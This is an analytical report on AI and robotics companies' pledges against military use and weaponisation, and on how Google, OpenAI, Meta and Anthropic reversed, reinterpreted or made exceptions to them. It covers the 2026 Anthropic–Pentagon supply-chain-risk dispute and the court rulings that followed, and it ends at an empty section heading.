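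In their letter, the six companies asked the rest of the industry to make similar pledges not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the arming of robots, but their own pledge goes only as far as "support". A manufacturer that sells a robot with a standard mounting rail to an unknown buyer may well enable someone to attach a gun, but it would be hard to call that support. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, quotes the pledge as a promise not to "enable others", which makes it sound stricter than it was.

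Unitree had faced this problem before it signed the letter. In August 2022 Russian media showed a robot that closely resembled its Go1 carrying a rocket launcher at a Moscow arms fair. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022), co-founder Chen Li replied that all the company's products were for civilians and it did not support military applications. The company also said it could not trace the robot and blamed resellers. The letter it signed two months later does not mention resellers.

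Sightings of armed robots continued after the letter. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. According to CNN (2024), a soldier said it could scout, identify the enemy and "strike the target", though a remote operator controlled it. CNN did not name the manufacturer, but Kharon identified the model as Unitree's B1. A Chinese military video from April 2025 shows a robot firing a rifle, with the logo of Unitree's Go2 visible on it. That July a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of two Unitree dogs in a military training exercise, one with a rifle and the other launching a rocket across an athletics field.

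These were more than publicity stunts if, as *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* reports, Chinese ground forces have progressively fielded modified Go2s across their western command since 2024. US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 in the autumn of 2023. In an exercise by Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates, robots that looked identical to Unitree's B2 accompanied soldiers clearing buildings, according to the defence publisher Janes (2026).

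None of this shows that Unitree fitted the weapons, and the company may well have kept its promise not to weaponise its own products. In a 2025 statement quoted by the website ThreatBeat, it said it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. It has also said that it does not sell to China's military, and it remains unclear how the army got the robots.

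The promise to review customers looks weaker. Kharon reviewed procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, the North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that it wanted its Unitree purchase for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen the document, and universities buy robot dogs for many innocent reasons. But a weapons school should have been among the easiest cases for a supplier that had promised to look carefully at intended uses "when possible".

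Unitree did not answer questions from Kharon or from Martina, who covered the company for Reuters in August 2026. Its silence is hard to interpret, because rules that China introduced in March 2025 restrict what anyone may publish about the military. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that Unitree could not disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots without breaking the law. If so, a Chinese signatory cannot show the public whether it has kept the pledge.

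Boston Dynamics is a clearer case of a signatory giving up business to follow the letter. In 2026 it dropped a sale of Spot robots to a firm that equips police departments, Semafor reported. The robots would have carried non-lethal devices such as "flash-bang" grenades, for use against armed or barricaded suspects, and the company's ethics committee had at first approved the deal. Executives withdrew after employees objected, and a spokesperson said the sale risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". The letter does not define a weapon, so it could be read to support either decision, and it had an effect here because people inside the company were prepared to argue about what it meant.

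### Reversals, reinterpretations and exceptions

A firm reverses a commitment when it withdraws or rewrites the text to allow conduct it used to rule out. It reinterprets a commitment when it keeps the words but reads them differently, as Boston Dynamics' ethics committee did for a while with flash-bangs. It makes an exception when it lifts the rule for some customers but keeps it for most. All three differ from a breach, in which a firm acts against a commitment it still professes. Companies usually describe their changes as updates or clarifications, so classifying a change requires comparing what the firm would refuse before and after it.

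#### Google

Google's 2018 principles came out of an employee protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The company promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, a clause that Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* quotes in part. But in the same announcement, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that "we will continue our work with governments and the military" in other areas. BetaNews' *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI* (2018) gives his list of these areas, which includes cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

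The phrase "principal purpose" was also open to interpretation. Causing injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose image classifier, even if an air force uses it to find targets, though one could argue that such a use was its "implementation". Google itself would have decided whether that argument held. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

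On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications that it would not pursue, including the weapons clause. SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the two versions and reported that the new text commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law". This is a reversal, because a weapon that complies with international law would have fallen under the old prohibition but does not conflict with the new principles.

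Google's explanation is in *Responsible AI*, a post by Hassabis and the senior vice-president James Manyika. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. According to a report carried by Fortune (2025), a spokesperson asked about the missing promises referred the news agency AFP to this post, which did not mention them. The report also noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but does not prove motive, and the competition that Hassabis and Manyika described was real.

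Hassabis had signed the letters of 2015 and 2017 and the pledge of 2018, which still bears DeepMind's name. This is not strictly a contradiction, because a company can agree to build some weapons and still refuse to build autonomous ones. But Google's own principles no longer settle whether it refuses to build autonomous weapons, so anyone who wants to know has to rely on DeepMind's 2018 signature. Google (2026) confirmed in its next annual report on responsible AI that the 2025 version of the principles continued to guide its work.

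#### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The rewritten policy dropped "military and warfare" but still told customers not to use the service to "develop or use weapons" or to injure people. The company said it wanted a shorter set of rules that people could remember and apply. It added that some national-security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop. It said the old wording had left unclear whether such work was acceptable.

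OpenAI reversed its military ban and kept its weapons ban, but presented the change as a clarification. That description has some merit, because a ban on "military and warfare" could mean a ban on fighting alone or on any work for a defence ministry. On either reading, though, the old policy excluded help with planning a military operation, while the new one excluded it only if the help counted as using a weapon or harming someone.

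OpenAI then, in effect, reinterpreted its weapons ban. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence-technology firm Anduril to improve systems that detect and bring down hostile drones. The company said this was consistent with its policies because the purpose was to protect people from attack, not to harm them. Many would still call a system that shoots down aircraft a weapon. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its rules again, keeping a ban on developing, procuring or using weapons and requiring its own "review and approval" for national-security uses. By 2026, when it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, the most important limits on this work were in a contract.

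#### Meta

Meta kept its ban on military use of its Llama models but made exceptions to it. The models' acceptable-use policy prohibited uses in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 the company announced that US defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama anyway. It made the same exception for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and in September 2025 extended it to more allies in Europe and Asia and to NATO and EU institutions. The exempted countries now account for much of the world's military spending.

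Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. Meta's announcement came within days of press reports about ChatBIT, a Chinese military model built on Llama. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. A usage policy can do little once a model is available for download. The prohibition restrained law-abiding American contractors who wanted permission, but had no practical effect on the Chinese army.

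#### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also made exceptions to its usage policy. In June 2024 it said that contractual exceptions allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy's restrictions on designing or using weapons, on disinformation and on malicious cyber operations would remain. Under a published note on the policy, the company may "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. It gave as its reason that such agencies could do valuable work with the models, such as warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act.

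Anthropic decides who qualifies for the exception, and most of the details are in contracts that the public cannot read. But the public can see the limits of this kind of exception, because the company has to say which restrictions still apply. Anthropic's refusal to give up two of them, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

Privacy International and PAX conclude that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". This fairly describes what Google did to its weapons clause and what OpenAI did to its military ban. It fits Meta less well and Anthropic least, since both kept a general rule and Anthropic also kept limits on its government customers. But all four firms ended up permitting more military use than they had a few years earlier.

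### The argument for supplying armed forces

The four companies gave overlapping reasons that together form one argument: democracies should lead in AI, including its military uses; if one firm refuses to supply them, a rival will build the systems anyway; and a careful supplier is better than a careless one, so a careful firm should accept the work. The conclusion depends on all three premises, though not every company has stated all of them.

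#### "Democracies should lead"

The case for democratic leadership in AI is that elected governments answer to voters, courts and a free press, so they are less likely to misuse a powerful technology or get away with misusing it. If an authoritarian state had a large military advantage in AI, neighbours such as Ukraine or Taiwan would have good reason to worry.

One objection is that a country can lead in AI without leading in AI weapons. It could have the best models and the strongest AI industry while its companies declined some kinds of weapons work, which was roughly Google's position from 2018 to 2025. Another is that "democracies" is a loose category. Google refers in its post to governments "sharing these values" but doesn't list them or say what happens when an elected government breaks the law of war. The researchers who wrote in 2015 raised a more basic objection, that if any major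 power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race was "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would become cheap and end up with terrorists and dictators. On that view, the leading country gains an advantage for a few years and then has to live with the arms race it started.

The history of the robot dog gives this worry some support. Martina reports that Unitree based its most successful designs on research funded by the US Army and other military programmes. The findings were public, and Unitree did nothing improper in using them. An engineer who helped build the Mini Cheetah robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched it almost "to the millimeter". Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and Chinese soldiers have trained with armed ones. The United States led in inventing these robots but lost its lead in production.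 This suggests that a lead is worth less and lasts less long than supporters of democratic leadership assume, though it does not refute their case.

#### "Rivals will build it anyway"

There is good evidence that when some firms refuse military work, a market remains for others. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign the 2022 letter, has shipped about 1,000 robots, mostly to military and government customers. Tangermann (2026) reported in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that Foundation, a San Francisco company, had signed a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid robot soldiers. Google withdrew from Project Maven, and US forces now use a Maven system from Palantir.

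But even if an army can find a substitute, it may be worse, cost more or arrive later. In September 2023 the US Army, the richest in the world, obtained a waiver from rules that favour American products so that it could buy two Unitree Go2 robot dogs. It said that American firms did not make enough alternatives "of a satisfactory quality". Reuters could not establish whether the purchase went ahead. The few companies that develop the most capable AI models are probably harder still to replace, so a refusal by one of them could delay a project or make it worse, whether or not that is desirable.

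In this argument, "rivals" can also mean either China or other American firms, and a firm can't easily claim both that its country needs it to compete with China and that another American firm would replace it. If an American firm refuses defence work, the United States may end up weaker, but only if no other American firm steps in. If another would do the work just as well, the refusal does the country no harm and the firm is free to follow its conscience.

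There is also a moral objection that others' willingness to do something wrong does not make it right. This is more persuasive to people who think autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves than to those who object only to their consequences. When every firm builds because it expects the others to, each helps make the others' predictions come true. Companies use joint pledges to try to avoid this, since each gives up less by refusing if its competitors refuse too. The 2022 letter had six signatories and needed many more to achieve this.

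#### "A careful supplier is better than a careless one"

This step can answer the objection that any one firm is replaceable. Even if some American firm will certainly do the work, it may still matter which one, because a careful supplier might test its system more thoroughly, warn the customer about failures and insist on limits that a careless competitor would not. A general who is going to use a language model anyway is better off with one whose developer admits its errors.

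This holds only if the firm is more careful than the company that would replace it, and firms are not impartial judges of that. The firm also needs some control over the product after delivery. Boston Dynamics employees pointed out that the company could not control the situations in which police would use Spot. A software supplier can in principle cut off access or watch for forbidden uses, but it may see very little of what happens on a classified network.

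The firm also has to stay careful under pressure from the customer. If a defence ministry can drop a supplier for insisting on limits, the careful firm either gives way, and its care makes little difference, or loses the contract to the careless competitor it meant to keep out. The argument works best when the careful firm has something the customer cannot get elsewhere, but that is also when rivals are least likely to build the system anyway.

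Privacy International and PAX argue that decision-support systems speed up finding and attacking targets so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible. If they are right, the supplier's care matters little, because the harm comes from how fast people use the product and not from defects in it. Their argument is probably too strong as a general claim, since a commander can choose to slow down, though a supplier rarely makes that choice.

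The argument best supports supplying a democratic government under limits that the firm can enforce, and gives much less support to removing written limits altogether. Google could already work with the military on many things under its 2018 principles, and it could have made exceptions for particular governments to do more, as Meta and Anthropic did. A company that claims to be more careful than its competitors also has a reason to keep its limits public, because without them outsiders have no way to tell whether it is.

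### What a reversal does to a firm's place in rule-making

A firm that has withdrawn one voluntary limit will find it harder to persuade governments that voluntary limits are enough. This matters because the United States proposed non-binding guidelines at the Review Conference, and the drafts of industry guidelines rely on them too. Supporters of a treaty can cite the reversals, as Privacy International and PAX do when they call for binding rules on military AI and corporate accountability. The reversals therefore help the argument for a treaty, which some of the companies' largest customers reject.

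The reversal also weakens an argument that campaigners could make to diplomats in 2017, that the people who built the technology wanted action. The argument was good because it came from industry, and DeepMind's founders were the best-known AI developers calling for action. A diplomat can now answer that DeepMind's parent company has removed its own clause on weapons.

Dropping a rule against military work has mixed effects on a firm's freedom to speak. A company that sells nothing to armed forces can call for a ban without risking military sales, and most of the robot makers who signed the 2017 letter were probably in that position. Once it has signed a defence contract, the same call might threaten its revenue and annoy its customer. But a firm with a flat rule against military work has little experience of how its systems behave in military hands, and it would be awkward for it to help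 write guidelines for work it had said it would not do. Dropping the rule removes that awkwardness. Microsoft's part in UNIDIR's projects shows that selling to armed forces does not disqualify a firm from contributing.

On the public record, Google, OpenAI and Meta have sold to defence customers since reversing their limits on defence work, but have not helped write the rules for military AI. None of them has a named role in UNIDIR's projects or the GGE's recent papers. This suggests that the reversals did not make them readier to take part.

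A firm that adds exceptions to its pledge is probably better placed to help set rules than one that deletes the pledge. If it has kept some limits after negotiating with a defence ministry, it can show other governments a clause that a customer accepted, which is more useful to someone drafting rules than a statement of values. It can also explain where the difficulties were. But the ministry may later ask it to drop the remaining limits.

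Google has replaced a refusal of its own in its principles with a reference to widely accepted international law. States still dispute whether that law requires human control of autonomous weapons. Google's principles require little on this point under the American reading of the law, and a good deal more under that of Austria and the ICRC. Their meaning therefore now depends partly on negotiations in which the company has no visible part.

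## Government contracts as a reason to speak or stay silent

A defence ministry has its own views on the rules for military AI, and it can pay a supplier, share secrets with it or punish it. Each of these can change what the company is willing to say in public. The best evidence comes from the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Two lawsuits made public e-mails and memoranda that both sides would normally have kept confidential.

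### How a contract affects a firm's part in rule-making

Revenue is the most obvious influence, since a firm that calls for a treaty on military AI may annoy a government that buys from it. This matters more when the firm earns more from that government. An arms manufacturer may get most of its income from one ministry, while a frontier lab sells mainly to businesses and consumers.

A contract can also give a firm access to classified work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A firm with this clearance can learn what armed forces want from a model and where the model falls short, which should make the firm a better adviser on rules. But it may learn less than expected. Anthropic, for example, could not read the prompts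 that the military sent to its Claude models or directly see how the military used them.

Contractors that do classified work must also keep it secret, so they cannot describe a secret operation to a meeting of 128 states that include Russia and China. They can still discuss their commercial models and their own tests, but a cautious legal department may prefer that employees avoid the subject altogether.

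Fear of retaliation is different from fear of losing a sale. A ministry that drops a supplier because it dislikes the terms is acting like any other customer. It is retaliating if it uses its other powers to punish the supplier, for example by turning other agencies or private customers against the firm. A firm can estimate the cost of a lost contract much more easily than the cost of retaliation.

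A contract term can act as a rule once a ministry puts it in all its AI contracts. This gives companies a reason to pay more attention to procurement officials than to diplomats, because the officials' wording takes effect much sooner.

### The 2025 awards and the January 2026 strategy

By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered the use of AI across the department.

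Anthropic was already supplying US defence and intelligence agencies, which had used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through partner companies. These partners accepted a usage policy that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so it relied on the customer to comply. The Pentagon granted the company its security clearance while these limits were in force.

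In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, then exchanged e-mails and draft clauses from early December to early March.

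Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers on 9 January 2026. In a section of his AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic was no longer negotiating over a single deployment, because an exception for one supplier would have broken a rule Hegseth had just made for all of them.

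### From negotiation to designation

In an e-mail of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behaved, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in military operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

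By then, both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever have a veto. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he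 might obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

Anthropic refused two days later. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that its product was essential to it.

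At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its own accounting.

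The formal determination followed on 3 March and was much narrower. Two days later, the company's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

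Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. In it he objected to terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He wrote that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, links this complaint to the US operation of 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the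 designation that he did not object to the use.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth issued two designations under two different laws, which led to two lawsuits. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one designation rests on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the other on section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from a 2018 act on federal supply chain security. Both laws allow the government to exclude a supplier, but they define the risk differently.

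| | Section 3252 | 2018 act (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful, designation set aside | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
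| Position in late November 2026 | No longer in force | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The early rulings on the two designations also differed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the one before her, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies.

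In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, because an open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage. By then, the government's lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic had presented undisputed evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but Lin thought this argument could apply to many software suppliers.

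The appeals court took the possibility of future changes more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It would therefore need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would shape through training. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the act as aimed at deceptive conduct, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on a product's use.

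The two decisions differ less on the law than on the government's motives. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law. But Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its defence work, which suggests that the refusal mattered most. But the Pentagon could have responded to a refusal by buying from someone else, and the attempted boycott, the insults and the complaint about the press are hard to explain unless Anthropic's public criticism also mattered. Most plausibly, Anthropic lost the contract because of its refusal, and its public criticism made the punishment harsher.

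On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the full court rules, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

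The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending both designations, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It also shows that the company had something the government wanted, an advantage few suppliers could count on in a dispute with the Pentagon.

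### The terms that OpenAI and Google accepted

Within hours of the orders against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks. The extracts OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to have them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. A few days later, after criticism, it added wording against the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

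Less is public about Google's agreement, but press reports in April 2026 described a contract for classified work that allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly states that the system is not meant for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A supplier can enforce much less with a statement of intended use than with a prohibition.

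All three companies therefore named the same two dangers, but they differed on whether their limits should still apply when the law allowed the use. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even then. OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where another rule requires human control, so the Pentagon could loosen it by changing its own policy. Google's reported terms leave lawful decisions to the government. OpenAI's technical measures might still give it some practical control, since a filter run by the supplier can block a request whatever the contract says. Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone of that message, which he had written as a competitor on the day his own company lost its government work.

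A clause that permits every lawful use depends, as Google's revised principles do, on the law of war, which is disputed. Under the US interpretation of that law, the clause does not rule out autonomous weapons. If the United States joined a treaty that prohibited some of them, the clause would exclude those weapons without being renegotiated.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The Pentagon agreement was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. Anthropic put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $5 billion in August 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. The agreement was therefore worth at most about 2% of annualised revenue soon after Anthropic won it, and about 0.7% when Hegseth set his deadline.

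Anthropic's executives gave much larger figures when they asked the courts for help in March, according to *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The head of public-sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. If defence contractors cut ties with the company, most of its expected public-sector revenue of more than $500 million could disappear. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce company-wide revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars", which is interpreted in the table as at least $2 billion.

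| Possible loss | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 agreement at its ceiling, per year | $100 million | 0.7% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts, per year | More than $150 million | 1.1% |
| Expected public-sector revenue, per year | More than $500 million | 3.6% |
| All customers, including contractors' unrelated business | At least $2 billion | 14% |

On these figures, the possible loss across all customers was at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual revenue. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The greater threat was that the Pentagon would drive away other customers, most of whom had no part in the dispute and would have had to choose between Claude and their own defence work.

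The estimates need some caution because they come from a company that had to persuade a judge it was suffering serious harm. Rao's also depends on a guess about how many customers would read the orders in the broadest way. Anthropic was growing so fast that its 2026 revenue was likely to exceed $14 billion, which would make all the percentages smaller. But the estimated wider loss is so much larger than the value of the agreement that halving Rao's estimate would not change the conclusion.

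The biggest threat, Hegseth's order against "any commercial activity", had the weakest legal basis, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it. The designation that survives covers defence work, where Anthropic estimated that hundreds of millions in revenue were at risk. An order that a court will probably overturn can still do damage in the meantime. Law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with their worries.

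If a defence-technology firm earned most of its money from the Pentagon, losing the contract would ruin it, and the government would not need to threaten anything else. Anthropic's example is therefore a poor guide to what such a firm could safely say.

### The case for leaving the decision to the government

The Pentagon argues that contracts should permit every lawful use, and that it may exclude a supplier that refuses. It reasons that an elected government decides how its armed forces fight, within the law, so a supplier that forbids a lawful use takes over part of that decision. It also argues that a military cannot safely rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation.

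Anthropic accepts that military decisions belong to elected government. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The principle is persuasive because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, while almost nobody affected by a military operation has any say over an AI company. Hegseth made the same point more aggressively, writing of "unelected tech executives".

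It is less clear that a restriction amounts to taking over the decision. Suppliers often sell products with limits, and a manufacturer that certifies a helicopter for a certain weight is not making the army's decisions. But a weight limit is based on what the helicopter can carry, while a ban on domestic surveillance is based on a view of what the state ought to do, so the Pentagon has good reason to treat the two differently. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. If he is right, the company would have had something close to a veto in practice. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but having to decide on exceptions by phone could still put a company executive in an awkward position during a battle.

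The premise about reliability in an operation also has some support. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Even without a hidden switch, a commander whose missile defences must react within seconds might have to ask a lawyer whether using Claude in them counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", and the lawyer might not know. But the military used Claude under these limits for many months, and Amodei knew of no case in which the limits had held it back.

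The argument supports the "all lawful purposes" clause better than it supports the designation. Lin and Anthropic both accepted that a ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse them and buy elsewhere. To justify the designation, the Pentagon also has to argue that ending its own purchases would leave Claude inside products it buys from other contractors. The appeals court accepted this and allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that nothing in the record explained why those rules would not have been enough. Her answer is persuasive, although the appeals court was applying a law that gives the secretary more discretion.

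Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little. Officials could reply that they were defending the principle that such decisions are theirs, whatever they want at the moment. That position is coherent, but it also gives Anthropic a reason not to rely on a spokesperson's assurance, since a later secretary might want something else.

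### The case for keeping the two limits

Anthropic gave a different argument for each limit. On weapons, Amodei argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets without a person, and that mistakes could kill American soldiers and civilians. He said the company should not knowingly supply a product for a use it cannot perform safely. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon declined.

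The premise about reliability is plausible, and Anthropic was in a good position to know. Language models sometimes produce wrong answers that sound confident, and a developer sees far more of these than any single customer. Two of the appeals judges treated the model's unpredictability as a reason to distrust the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is at least as good a reason to keep the model out of decisions about whom to kill.

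A contract may not need to contain the limit. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before approving it, and it could find the same weaknesses and decide not to use the model in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's ban would then make no difference. The ban would matter if the tests missed something or if a commander under pressure accepted the risk, so the case for it depends on how far one trusts the military to judge its own tools. Once models become reliable enough, Anthropic would need another reason to keep the limit. Amodei's remark that such weapons lack "proper guardrails" suggests that concern about oversight might be one.

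Amodei's argument about surveillance rests on a gap in the law, not on faults in the model. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do so for millions of people. Existing law did not anticipate this, so a use that Amodei considers incompatible with democratic values can still be lawful. On this view, a clause that permits all lawful uses gives too little protection.

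Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei said some of it is legal. Both could be right if they meant different things by the term. Someone who takes it to mean wiretapping without a warrant will agree with Parnell, but his assurance may not cover the bulk analysis of purchased records. A contract could have settled this by defining the term, which was presumably one reason the two sides spent three months exchanging drafts.

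The strongest objection to Anthropic here is that Congress should close gaps in the law, and a company has no special authority to do it. Technical knowledge helps show that a gap exists, but it gives nobody the right to decide how much surveillance a society should accept. Anthropic can reply that it decided only what to sell, and that the Pentagon remained free to buy from a company with fewer scruples. This is a good answer, but it becomes weaker if very few firms make the most capable models, because a refusal by one of them then starts to work like a rule for everyone.

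### Did the contract silence Anthropic?

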